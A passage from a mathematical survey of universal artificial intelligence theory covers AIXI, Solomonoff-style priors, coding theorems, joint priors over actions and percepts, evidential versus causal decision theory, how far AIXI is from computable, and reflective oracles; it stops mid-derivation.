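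To show that the two definitions of ξ agree up to a constant factor, we need an inequality in each direction. The mixture dominates the program sum because the program sum is itself a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure. For the other direction, Hutter needs, for each ν, a chronological machine T that produces percepts with exactly the probabilities of ν when coin tosses supply its program. The universal machine can imitate T if its own program begins with a description of T. If this description has K(ν) bits, up to a constant, the programs that begin with it contribute about 2^−K(ν) · ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t) to the sum. The program sum is therefore at least that large, and the equivalence follows.

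Hutter's paper states that T exists but explicitly omits the proof. The corresponding result for sequences is standard, and *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) states it as a lemma. In the interactive case, the machine must also output each percept before the next action arrives.

### Building a machine by memory allocation

The missing machine comes from the proof by Chernov and colleagues that every lower semicomputable on-line semimeasure describes a coin-tossing machine. Their method, which they call *memory allocation*, assigns each history a subset of the interval from 0 to 1 whose total length equals the semimeasure's value for that history. The empty history gets the whole interval. Adding an action to a history leaves its set unchanged. Adding a percept then selects a subset of that set, and the subsets for different percepts do not overlap. How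 the set is divided may depend on the action.

The machine tosses coins to produce the binary digits of a random number α between 0 and 1. After each action, it outputs the percept whose set contains α. The probability of a history is then the length of its set, as required.

In the noisy copy environment, for example, if the first action is 0, percept 0 corresponds to the interval from 0 to 0.9 and percept 1 to the interval from 0.9 to 1. If the first action is 1, the intervals are swapped. Suppose the agent takes action 0 twice and α = 0.85. The first percept is 0. In the second round, the interval from 0 to 0.9 divides at 0.81, with the lower part for percept 0, so the second percept is 1. The set for this history is the interval from 0.81 to 0.9, and its length, 0.09, is the history's probability.

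If ν is only lower semicomputable, the machine can only approximate these lengths from below. It assigns parts of the interval using the current approximations and assigns more whenever a value rises. In the trimming example, the first two percepts after action 0 keep the values 0.5 and 0.4, so a set of length 0.1 is never assigned. If α falls in that set, the machine searches forever without outputting a percept. Otherwise, it can confirm which set contains α after finitely many steps, using finitely many digits of α.

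Trimmed approximations always leave the room needed to extend a set, because they satisfy Hutter's inequality at every stage and so the percepts never require more room than the parent already has. The assignment procedure is the same for every ν, so a description of the machine is only a constant number of bits longer than a program for ν. This supplies the step that Hutter left out.

Chernov and colleagues then obtain a largest on-line semimeasure in two lines. A universal machine picks one of the machines at random, giving each a positive probability, and then imitates it. If it picks the machine for ν with probability w, it assigns every history at least w times the value ν assigns. The list needs no trimming, because a machine that outputs each percept before reading the next action satisfies Hutter's inequality automatically. The hard part is proving that every semimeasure has a machine,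 because the approximations must leave enough room.

### On-line complexity

The length of the shortest program that produces the percepts is closely related to ξ. Chernov and colleagues define the *on-line decision complexity*

KR(a1 → e1; …; an → en)

as the length of the shortest interactive program that outputs e1 after reading a1, then outputs e2 after reading a2, and so on. They prove that, up to a constant, this is at most the complexity of the percepts without any actions, and at least their complexity when the program can read all the actions in advance. Receiving the actions one at a time can therefore help, and receiving all of them beforehand can help more.

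The differences in program length can be as large as the data. Suppose coin tosses determine 1,000 binary actions, and each percept copies the action just before it. A short interactive program can produce the percepts for any number of rounds. A program without access to the actions would need about 1,000 bits, because the percepts are themselves random.

Now suppose each percept equals the *next* action, and the last percept is 0. A program that has the whole action sequence can shift it by one place. An interactive program must output e1 before it reads a2, so each action arrives one round too late, and the program again needs about 1,000 bits.

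A *coding theorem* relates the lengths of programs to probabilities. Let KA be −log2 ξ(e1:n ‖ a1:n), and let KR be the on-line decision complexity of the same history. Then, up to additive constants,

KR ≤ KA ≤ KR + 2·log2 KR.

If the shortest interactive program that reproduces a history's percepts is 1,000 bits long, ξ gives those percepts a probability between about 2^−1020 and 2^−1000, ignoring the constants. ξ therefore gives a history's percepts a high probability exactly when a short interactive program reproduces them.

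The right-hand inequality comes from choosing a program at random. A machine picks a length k with probability proportional to 1/k², then picks k bits by tossing a fair coin. Each program of length k therefore has probability proportional to 2^−k/k², and its negative logarithm is k + 2·log2 k, up to a constant.

The left-hand inequality is harder, because the programs must not depend on future actions. Chernov and colleagues allocate all the programs of a given length n in advance, so that at least k of them produce any history whose probability exceeds k·2^−n. For example, there are eight programs of length 3. If the percepts 0 and 1 have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 after action 0, they get four and three programs respectively, because 0.6 exceeds 4/8 and 0.4 exceeds 3/8.

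Suppose percept 0 occurs and the agent then takes action 1. If the two possible histories then have values 0.3 and 0.28, each value exceeds 2/8, so each history needs two programs from the four that produced the first percept. There are always enough programs, because the values of the longer histories add up to no more than the value of the shorter one. The same four programs may divide differently for another second action, since each program reads the action before it outputs the second percept.

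If the environment is computable, the programs can be ordinary binary numbers. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (2025) gives each history an interval whose length is the history's value, and splits it into a left part for percept 0 and a right part for percept 1. We can calculate the boundaries in advance. A number inside the interval serves as the program, and an algorithm recovers each percept by checking which part contains the number.

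### Why proper probability measures are not enough

Trimming can't produce a list of only those environments that always return a percept, though such a list would be simpler to use. It removes excess probability but never adds any to bring a total up to 1. If the percept values sum to 0.9 at some stage, no algorithm can determine in general whether later stages will add the remaining 0.1.

The deeper obstacle is that a lower semicomputable function without missing probability is computable. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) contains this result for ordinary distributions. Suppose the probabilities of two outcomes add up to 1, and we have found that they are at least 0.30 and 0.69. The probability of the first outcome then lies between 0.30 and 0.31. As the lower bounds improve, we can compute it to any precision. The same argument shows that a lower semicomputable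 environment without missing probability is computable, because once we fix the actions, the probabilities of all percept sequences of a given length add up to 1.

No computable prior ρ dominates all computable environments. As in Putnam's argument, a computable environment can compute ρ's predictions and always return a percept to which ρ assigns a low probability, say below 0.6 if there are two possible percepts. The environment assigns probability 1 to the percepts it returns, but their joint probability under ρ is multiplied by less than 0.6 in every round and is at most about one billionth after 40 rounds. Dominance would require that probability to stay above a positive constant. Leike and Hutter use a similar construction to rule out dominance for sequences.

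*Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) gives this as one reason for introducing semicomputable measures. The argument fails for the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures because an adversary with no upper bounds on the predictions cannot reliably find a low-probability percept.

We can still take a weighted average of only the computable environments. This average dominates all of them but is not itself computable. If its weights add up to 1, it loses no probability, so it would be computable if it were lower semicomputable. It is therefore not lower semicomputable either. It can still be *limit computable*, which means that a program's outputs converge to its values, even if they rise and fall on the way. A forum post, *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, describes such a procedure for sequences. It converts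 every Turing machine into a computable measure and leaves a machine unchanged if it already computes one.

The restriction is therefore possible if we give up approximation from below. But going further in this direction brings back the original problem. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* proves that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

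A universal mixture of lower semicomputable semimeasures loses probability at every step. Wood and colleagues prove that a universal prior on sequences loses at least a fraction c·2^−K(n) of its value after every string of length n, for some constant c > 0. This is because adding a description of n and a fixed number of bits turns any program into one that prints n symbols and then stops. The same argument applies to ξ, using programs that answer n actions and then stop, whatever the next action is.

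### Two classes of environments

So far, we have called an environment lower semicomputable if we can approximate the probability of its whole percept sequence, ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t), from below. Leike and Hutter use this condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead requires that we can approximate each one-step probability ν(e_t | h a_t) from below, where h is the history before round t.

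The one-step condition is stronger. If we can approximate every one-step probability from below, the products of these approximations converge from below to the probability of the whole sequence, so the class of one-step environments lies inside the class that Leike and Hutter use. The one-step class is also easier to list. The percept values in each step must sum to at most 1, and because this limit is an exact number, trimming works without the factor (1 − 1/t).

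Recovering single-step probabilities from their products requires division, which causes the same difficulty as it does for M's predictions. If the estimate for a history rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the estimate for its continuation stays at 0.4, the ratio of continuation to history drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

This fails for an environment that ignores the agent's actions and generates percepts with the probabilities of M, so that ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t) = M(e1:t). These values are lower semicomputable, but the one-step probabilities are M's predictions, which Leike and Hutter proved are not lower semicomputable. The environment therefore belongs to the larger class but not to the smaller one.

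The two classes agree on all environments that lose no probability. Such an environment is computable if its sequence probabilities are lower semicomputable, and we can carry out the division for any computable environment wherever the history has positive probability. A mixture over either class therefore dominates every computable environment.

However, the smaller class does not contain its own mixture. If we could approximate the mixture's one-step probabilities from below, Sterkenburg's argument about M's predictions would give a computable percept sequence on which the mixture makes a bad forecast infinitely often. But an environment that returns this sequence regardless of the agent's actions is computable, so it belongs to the smaller class and the mixture dominates it. The mixture's one-step probabilities along the sequence must then converge to 1, contradicting the bad forecasts.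 The mixture over one-step environments is lower semicomputable as a function of whole histories, so it belongs to the larger class.

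## Treating actions as data: one prior over the whole history

The mixture ξ predicts percepts but does not model where the actions come from. But a real agent runs on hardware that obeys the same physical laws as everything it observes. If one set of rules produces both the actions and the percepts, a single prior should cover both. The obvious candidate is M, applied to the whole history a1 e1 a2 e2 …. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, recalls once thinking this change was a brilliant solution, but now considers the result a worse theory of intelligence. According to Wyeth and Hutter, most researchers had assumed that the idea fails, and nobody had analysed it in detail.

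### Learning from one's own actions

One argument for a joint prior is that an agent may not fully control what it does. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions and never predicts them, so it would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. With a prior over the whole history, the robot can learn that its actions become erratic after it enters such a room.

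Another argument is that an agent's actions can be evidence about other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that agents often resemble each other, because they have a common origin, like organisms that share genes, or because they found similar solutions to similar problems. The extreme case is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

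Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.6 that its opponent is an exact copy, and that any other opponent cooperates with probability 0.5. If the agent cooperates, its opponent cooperates with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which gives an expected reward of 1.6. If the agent defects, its opponent defects with probability 0.8, and the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates, and with these rewards it does so whenever the probability of a copy exceeds 1/2, however often other opponents cooperate. An agent that treats its opponent's move as independent of its own always defects, because defection earns 1 more against either move.

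M gives such resemblances a high prior probability. Suppose the agent plays a game against a copy of itself, and its policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and the rest of the game takes 100. A single program for the whole history can describe the policy once and use it for both players, so it takes about 1,100 bits. Separate programs for the agent and for an environment containing the copy take about 2,100 bits in total. The single program therefore has about 2^1000 times the weight of the separate pair.

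### The induced environment and joint AIXI

To plan, an agent needs to know how the percepts depend on its actions, including actions that M considers unlikely. The *induced environment* env(M) keeps M's one-step predictions of the percepts and leaves out its predictions of the actions:

env(M)(e1:t ‖ a1:t) = M(e1 | a1) · M(e2 | a1 e1 a2) · … · M(e_t | a1 e1 … a_t).

Each factor is the ratio M(h a_t e_t)/M(h a_t), where h is the history before round t. These ratios are always defined because M gives every finite history a positive probability. env(M) is a chronological semimeasure because it is a product of one-step percept probabilities.

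*Joint AIXI* is the agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward under env(M). It plans like AIXI, but with env(M) in place of ξ.

Joint AIXI does not solve the robot's problem. M may predict that the robot will misbehave in the radioactive room, but the agent ignores this prediction when it plans and assumes that it will carry out all its later choices. Wyeth therefore prefers an agent that chooses only its next action and uses the joint prior to predict everything afterwards, including its own later actions, so that it can learn to avoid the room.

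The agent can also be too cautious. In one of Wyeth's examples, the agent is an excellent swimmer that wants to reach another island. After jumping into the water, it could swim across or choose to sink. If it isn't sure that it will choose to swim, it may never jump, and then it never learns that it would have swum.

Joint AIXI's policy is probably not lower semicomputable, so the histories it produces may not come from any of the semimeasures in M. In that case, Solomonoff's theorem gives no guarantee about its predictions, which is why later work enlarged the hypothesis class. Joint AIXI still uses its past and present actions as evidence, and this alone makes it behave differently from AIXI.

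### How actions shift the weights

We can see this effect by writing M as a mixture of hypotheses ν_i with prior weights w_i. After history h and action a_t, the prediction for the percept e_t is

M(e_t | h a_t) = Σ w_i · ν_i(h a_t e_t) / M(h a_t).

Multiplying and dividing each term by ν_i(h a_t) turns this into a weighted average of the hypotheses' own predictions:

M(e_t | h a_t) = Σ w_i(h a_t) · ν_i(e_t | h a_t), where w_i(h a_t) = w_i · ν_i(h a_t) / M(h a_t).

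The numbers w_i(h a_t) are the *posterior weights*, and they add up to 1. They already take account of the action a_t, although its percept has not yet arrived. Compared with the weight w_i(h) before the action,

w_i(h a_t) = w_i(h) · ν_i(a_t | h) / M(a_t | h).

A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it assigned the action a higher probability than M did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. The percept then changes the weights by the same rule. In ξ, only the percepts change the weights, because its hypotheses assign no probabilities to actions.

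For example, suppose there are two hypotheses, ν1 with prior weight 0.75 and ν2 with prior weight 0.25. Under ν1, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.2 and then receives percept 1 with probability 0.1. Under ν2, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9. The action does not affect the percept under either hypothesis.

If the agent takes action 1, we multiply each prior weight by the probability of that action under the corresponding component, which gives 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for ν1 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for ν2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.35, gives posterior weights of about 0.43 and 0.57. The joint prior then assigns percept 1 a probability of 0.43 × 0.1 + 0.57 × 0.9, or about 0.56. A chronological mixture with the same prior weights keeps them at 0.75 and 0.25 after the action and assigns percept 1 a probability of 0.30.

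| | Joint prior | Chronological mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of ν2 at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight of ν2 after action 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Probability of percept 1 after action 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Weight of ν2 after action 1 and percept 1 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

If the agent takes action 0 instead, the weight of ν2 falls to 0.08 under the joint prior, and percept 1 has probability only 0.16. The induced environment therefore behaves as if action 1 made percept 1 more likely, though it does not under either hypothesis.

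This can change the agent's decision. Suppose percept 1 is worth 1 and taking action 1 subtracts 0.2. Under the joint prior, action 1 has an expected value of 0.56 − 0.20 = 0.36, compared with 0.16 for action 0, so the agent takes action 1. Under the chronological mixture, the values are 0.10 for action 1 and 0.30 for action 0, so the agent takes action 0.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

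Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent should pay in such cases. *Evidential decision theory* rates an action by the outcome we should expect on learning that the agent has taken it, while *causal decision theory* counts only what the action brings about. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the difference using a hidden state s, which may influence both the action and the percept. The evidential theory uses the probability of s given the action, P(s | a), and the causal theory uses P(s).

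In one example, a parasite that infects half the population makes people more likely to pet kittens. Infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8, and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting has utility 1 and infection has utility −10. An evidential agent puts the probability of infection at 0.8 if it pets the kitten and 0.2 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 1 − 8 = −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, so it doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent keeps the probability at 0.5 for both actions. Its expected utility is −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, so it pets the kitten. Petting doesn't cause infection, so the evidential agent gives up the utility of petting without preventing infection.

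The causal agent does worse in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking only the opaque box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the opaque box. The causal agent, which starts with even odds that the opaque box is full, expects $500,000 from the opaque box alone and $501,000 from both, so it takes both. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by the utility its agents obtain, and they conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

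In the joint prior, the hidden state is the hypothesis that generates the history. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways to predict the next percept, each using different evidence about this state.

| Rule | Evidence about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | The history and the next action |
| Policy-evidential | The history and all planned actions |
| Causal | The history only |

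The induced environment env(M) follows the action-evidential rule. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes causal planning as updating on percepts alone, which is also how ξ updates. The causal rule of Everitt and colleagues differs from ξ because it treats an action as evidence once the action is part of the history. With the hypotheses ν1 and ν2, their causal agent would predict percept 1 with probability 0.30 when choosing its action, as the chronological mixture does. But after taking action 1 and receiving percept 1, it would give ν2 a weight of 0.92, as the joint prior does.

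The policy-evidential rule matters when an agent plans several steps ahead. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that joint AIXI is somewhat short-sighted because it doesn't treat its intended later actions as evidence. In a longer version of the parasite example, the agent can first pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite. If it doesn't, it may meet a kitten. An action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays. A policy-evidential agent knows it would not pet a kitten if it met one and takes this as evidence of good health, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't pay.

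This example favours the action-evidential rule, but the rule can also make an agent avoid free information. Suppose the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once it has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it will take both boxes. It therefore expects $501,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it refuses to look.

For a universal prior, the evidential rule has one technical advantage, because it depends only on the probabilities of histories, which M gives. The causal rule also depends on which part of the uncertainty counts as the hidden state. Since M is one of the semimeasures in the mixture, we could treat it as a single hypothesis with no hidden state, and the causal and evidential predictions would then agree. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for where to put the uncertainty.

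### When policy and environment are independent

We can keep a prior over whole histories and still prevent actions from being evidence about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter do this by choosing a policy π and an environment ν independently. If the policies have weights ω_π and the environments have weights w_ν, a history has the probability

D(a1 e1 … a_t e_t) = Σ ω_π · w_ν · π(a1:t ‖ e<t) · ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t),

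where the sum runs over all pairs of lower semicomputable policies and environments. Because each weight is a product, the sum separates into two factors:

D(a1 e1 … a_t e_t) = (Σ ω_π · π(a1:t ‖ e<t)) · (Σ w_ν · ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t)).

The first factor is a mixture of policies, and the second is ξ. The first factor cancels in the one-step probability of a percept, so env(D) = ξ. AIXI therefore behaves like an agent that is uncertain about its own policy but believes it is unrelated to the environment. Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions, makes the same assumption.

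In the example with ν1 and ν2, we can separate the rule for actions from the rule for percepts and give each of ν2's rules an independent prior of 0.25. Taking action 1 raises the probability of ν2's action rule to 0.57, as before. The probability of its percept rule stays at 0.25, so percept 1 again has a probability of 0.30.

D is a lower semicomputable semimeasure on histories, so M dominates it. Wyeth and Hutter show that env(M) still does not dominate env(D), which is ξ. Their proof uses a result from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which shows that there are sequences in which every even bit copies the bit before it, yet M does not reliably learn to predict the copies. Dominance over histories is not enough because a hypothesis can predict every percept correctly and still lose weight in M if it assigns low probability to the agent's actions.

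### Mixing the induced environments

Wyeth and Hutter also consider a mixture that avoids this loss of weight. It first turns every hypothesis ν_i into an environment, and only then takes the average:

Z(e1:t ‖ a1:t) = Σ w_i · env(ν_i)(e1:t ‖ a1:t).

The weight of a hypothesis in Z changes only according to how well it predicts the percepts. In the example with ν1 and ν2, extracting the environment from each hypothesis and then mixing gives percept 1 a probability of 0.30 after action 1, whereas mixing the hypotheses before extracting the environment gives 0.56.

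Z dominates env(M) because M is one of the hypotheses ν_i, so env(M) appears in the sum with a positive weight. Z also dominates ξ, because one of the hypotheses combines ξ with a uniformly random policy, and that hypothesis induces the environment ξ.

Z thus contains both the evidential environment env(M) and the environment ξ, in which actions are never evidence. Wyeth and Hutter describe it as a mixture that gives some weight to both evidential and causal decision theory but updates these weights by the standards of causal decision theory. For instance, env(M) gains weight only if it predicts the percepts better than the other components do.

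The drawback is that Z cannot be approximated from below. An argument from the halting problem confirms Wyeth and Hutter's suspicion that extracting an environment can destroy this property. Suppose an action can be any whole number n ≥ 1. If there are only finitely many actions, the agent can spell out n over several rounds. Each action asks whether program n ever halts, and percepts 1 and 0 mean yes and no. In round k, let the hypothesis ν give

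- action n followed by percept 0 the probability 2^−n · 2^−k;
- action n followed by percept 1 the probability 2^−n · (1 − 2^−k) if program n halts, and 0 otherwise.

The probability of action n is the sum of these two numbers. We can approximate ν from below by running program n and adding the second number if the program halts. To find the induced environment, we divide each number by the probability of the action, which gives percept 0 probability 1 if program n never halts and percept 1 probability 1 − 2^−k if it does. The induced environment therefore answers any series of questions correctly with probability at least (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 0.29.

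Since env(ν) has a positive weight in Z, Z's values for correct series of answers have a positive lower bound. Let c be the largest such bound, and choose a correct series whose value is less than 1.5c. Whatever the next question, the correct answer has a value of at least c. By Hutter's inequality, the values for both answers add up to less than 1.5c, so the wrong answer has a value below 0.5c.

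If we could approximate Z from below, we could decide whether any given program halts. We would ask about the program after this series and improve the approximations for both answers until one exceeded a fixed rational number between 0.5c and c. That answer would be correct. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so Z is not lower semicomputable. The same argument shows that ξ doesn't dominate Z. If it did, ξ would also have a positive lower bound on correct series, and since we can approximate ξ from below, we could again solve the halting problem.

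Z is still limit computable, because a program can add up more and more terms of the mixture, using its current approximations to the numerators and denominators. *On the Computability of AIXI* lists M's one-step predictions as limit computable too.

Less is known about env(M). Its one-step probabilities are not lower semicomputable, but this alone does not rule out approximating their products from below. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ does not dominate env(M). If they are right, env(M) cannot be lower semicomputable, because ξ dominates every lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure. The halting example does not prove the conjecture, because the hypothesis ν may lose most of its weight in M when the agent asks about programs that never halt. ν gives those questions very low probabilities.

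## Priors that include the agent itself

Solomonoff's theorem requires *realizability*, meaning that the prior dominates the data-generating process. This condition probably fails for joint AIXI, and it can fail for AIXI when its environment contains a second AIXI. A third approach keeps ordinary Bayesian updating and enlarges the hypothesis class until it contains the agent.

Enlarging the class of hypotheses also changes the agent. Suppose player 1 adds player 2's optimal strategy to the hypotheses it considers. This changes player 1's beliefs and may change its own optimal strategy. Player 2 must then add this new strategy, which may change player 2's optimal strategy, and so on. Stopping this regress requires a class that already contains the optimal strategies of agents whose priors are over that class. Game theorists call finding such a class the *grain of truth* problem, after a condition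 that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993.

Some small classes satisfy the condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Against such an opponent, a player only has to decide when to defect first, so the best reply is another strategy of the same kind. However, this class covers only one known game, whereas a universal prior must cover every computable environment.

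### How hard AIXI is to compute

Leike and Hutter (2017) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that AIXI is not computable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then compute an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 in every round from its first departure onward. This environment has some positive weight in ξ, say 2^−100. AIXI would receive 0 in every round and learn to expect it, so its expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, would eventually fall below 2^−100. But under ξ, a departure is worth at least 2^−100, because it earns the maximum reward in this environment. AIXI would therefore depart from the actions the program computed, which is a contradiction.

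A deterministic policy that can be approximated from below is computable, because we can wait until the estimate for one action rises above 0 and conclude that the policy takes that action. AIXI's policy is not computable, so an environment that displays the moves of a second AIXI lies outside ξ's class.

Leike and Hutter use the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which sorts yes-or-no questions by difficulty, to measure how far AIXI is from being computable. For a probability or an expected reward, the question is whether it exceeds a given fraction.

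| Level | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Δ1 | Give the right answer and stop |
| Σ1 | Confirm every "yes", but perhaps run forever if the answer is "no" |
| Δ2 | Revise its answer finitely often and end with the right one |
| Π2 | Confirm every "no", if it can look up which programs halt |
| Δ3 | The same as Δ2, if it can look up which programs halt |
| Δ4 | The same as Δ2, if it can look up which programs halt on every input |

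Δ1 means computable, Σ1 means lower semicomputable, and Δ2 means limit computable. The values of ξ are Σ1. Its one-step predictions and the highest expected reward that an agent can achieve under ξ are both Δ2, because each is a ratio of quantities that we can approximate from below.

Ties can make it harder to choose the best action. If one action is better than another, the estimates of their values eventually separate and the choice settles, but if the values are equal, the estimates may keep changing order forever. A program that changes its choice only when another action looks better by a fixed margin switches finitely often and ends with a nearly optimal action. Using smaller margins in later rounds keeps the total loss below any chosen ε, which gives an *ε-optimal* policy.

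Leike and Hutter obtain these upper bounds:

| Policy | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| For a known computable environment without missing probability | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| For a known lower semicomputable environment | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| For ξ (AIXI) | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| For ξ, counting only histories that never end | Δ4 | Δ3 |

The last row uses Hutter's original definition of expected reward, which *On the Computability of AIXI* replaces partly because of its higher level.

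One construction shows how hard it can be to detect an exact tie between actions. Suppose the agent sees the number n of a program, while the environment randomly picks an input i that the agent doesn't see. Action β earns 1 in every later round. Action α earns the same if program n halts on input i, and 0 otherwise. The two actions are equally good exactly when program n halts on every input. An optimal agent that prefers α in ties must therefore decide whether program n halts on every input, a Π2 question that no limit-computable policy can answer for every n. An ε-optimal agent has an easier task because the inputs beyond some point have a tiny total probability, so it can ignore them.

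Leike and Hutter's results about AIXI itself are somewhat weaker than their summary that AIXI is not limit computable. Their tie example uses an environment built for the purpose. For AIXI under the newer definition, they show that its actions would solve the halting problem with some universal machines, but a limit-computable policy could do that too, so this does not rule out limit computability. The same holds for some ε-optimal versions, with ε = 1/9. The Π2 lower bound for AIXI applies only to the original definition.

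Expanding the class to all limit-computable environments in order to include these agents would recreate the problem at a higher level. No limit-computable prior dominates all such environments, so the new agent's prior would lie outside its own class.

### Questions to a reflective oracle

An *oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions for a program, including some that no program can answer by itself. A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs. Questions about programs that use the halting oracle require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, which answer questions about programs that use the same oracle.

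Consider machines that read a string x, may toss coins and consult the oracle, and print 0 or 1 or run forever. A question consists of a machine T, a string x and a fraction p, and asks whether T prints 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if for every T and x there is a number q such that

P(T prints 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T prints 0),

and the oracle answers "yes" whenever p < q and "no" whenever p > q. If p = q, it may answer at random, with any fixed probability of "yes".

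For example, suppose T prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. Then q can be any number from 0.5 to 0.7. The choice of q divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so their probabilities add up to 1. If q = 0.6, the oracle answers "yes" for p = 0.5, "no" for 0.75, "no" for 0.625 and "yes" for 0.5625. These four answers place q between 0.5625 and 0.625, and each further question halves the interval. A machine can therefore find q to any precision, but not exactly.

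The random answers prevent a paradox. A machine can obtain its own description, so it can query the oracle about whether it prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. Any constant answer would be wrong, because the machine would always print 0 after "yes" and always print 1 after "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the threshold at which random answers are allowed. If the query uses 1/3 instead of 1/2, the oracle must answer "yes" with probability 2/3.

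A reflective oracle's answers also do not necessarily reveal whether a program halts. Suppose T runs program n and prints 1 if it halts. If program n halts, q must be 1. If it never halts, q can be anything, including 1, so q = 1 does not show that program n halts.

### Why such an oracle exists

The definition of a reflective oracle is circular because the oracle's answers determine how the machines behave, and the machines' behaviour determines which answers are correct. Wyeth and colleagues extend the original existence proof to machines with more than two possible outputs. The proof starts with any table that lists a probability of "yes" for every question and completed output probabilities for every machine. This table determines a set of tables that would be correct if the machines received the first table's answers. A reflective oracle is a table that belongs to the set it determines.

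For the contradicting machine, let r be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". The machine then prints 1 with probability 1 − r. The correct answer is "yes" if r < 1/2 and "no" if r > 1/2, while any probability of "yes" is correct if r = 1/2. Only r = 1/2 is therefore self-consistent. A fixed-point theorem by Kakutani and Ky Fan guarantees a consistent table for all questions together. The theorem requires that any average of two correct tables also be correct, which holds because the oracle may randomize at the threshold.

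A program can find the table in the limit, although this proof does not give a method. At stage k, the program considers partial tables that answer the first k questions with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^−k. It runs the machines for k steps and rejects every table that their behaviour already contradicts. It then extends one of the remaining tables to stage k + 1, changing the old entries by at most 2^−(k+1), and backtracks if every extension is rejected.

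The search never runs out of tables, because rounded versions of a true reflective oracle pass every test. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program backtracks to it only finitely often, and the entries converge. However, the program cannot detect when it has backtracked for the last time. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found this construction in 2016 for two outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues extended it to any finite number.

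### One oracle for actions and percepts

Each machine now defines a proper probability measure, because the oracle completes its probabilities for the next symbol given the history so far. For histories, Wyeth and colleagues use a *typed* oracle, which makes the completed probabilities add up to 1 over actions when the next symbol is an action and over percepts when it is a percept.

With this oracle, a machine can estimate every one-step probability in the class to any precision, so it can also do the division that caused problems for lower semicomputable semimeasures, wherever the history has positive probability. We can multiply a policy by an environment to get a measure on histories, or split such a measure into a policy and an environment, and the results are still computable with the oracle. The joint and chronological descriptions of any single hypothesis are therefore interchangeable.

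For mixtures, the predictions depend on whether we average the hypotheses before or after extracting their environments. The oracle removes the computational obstacle, but the agent must still decide whether to treat its actions as evidence.

The class also contains a policy that dominates all the others. If the prior weights add up to exactly 1, an oracle machine can estimate the weighted average directly. Weights such as 2^−K add up to less than 1, and we can only approximate them from below, so the division problem returns. Wyeth and colleagues solve it with a machine that reads its own description and queries the oracle for its own completed predictions of the history so far. These give a denominator the machine can estimate to any precision. The oracle then fills in the missing probability, and the result dominates every policy in the class. The same method works for environments.

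This does not contradict the argument that no computable prior dominates all computable environments. Let ρ be the dominating environment, and consider an adversary that queries the oracle on whether ρ gives percept 1 a probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The adversary belongs to the class, so ρ must learn to predict it. But whenever the oracle's answer is certain, ρ gives the actual percept a probability of at most 1/2. If ρ's predictions converge, this can happen only finitely often, so from some point on ρ must assign exactly 1/2 to each percept. The adversary's choice must then approach a fair coin toss, which means it can no longer choose its percepts reliably.

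### Optimal agents inside the class

The oracle also solves the problem of ties. Suppose an agent has two actions, α and β, with values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1. We construct a machine that prints α with probability

½·(V(α) − V(β) + 1)

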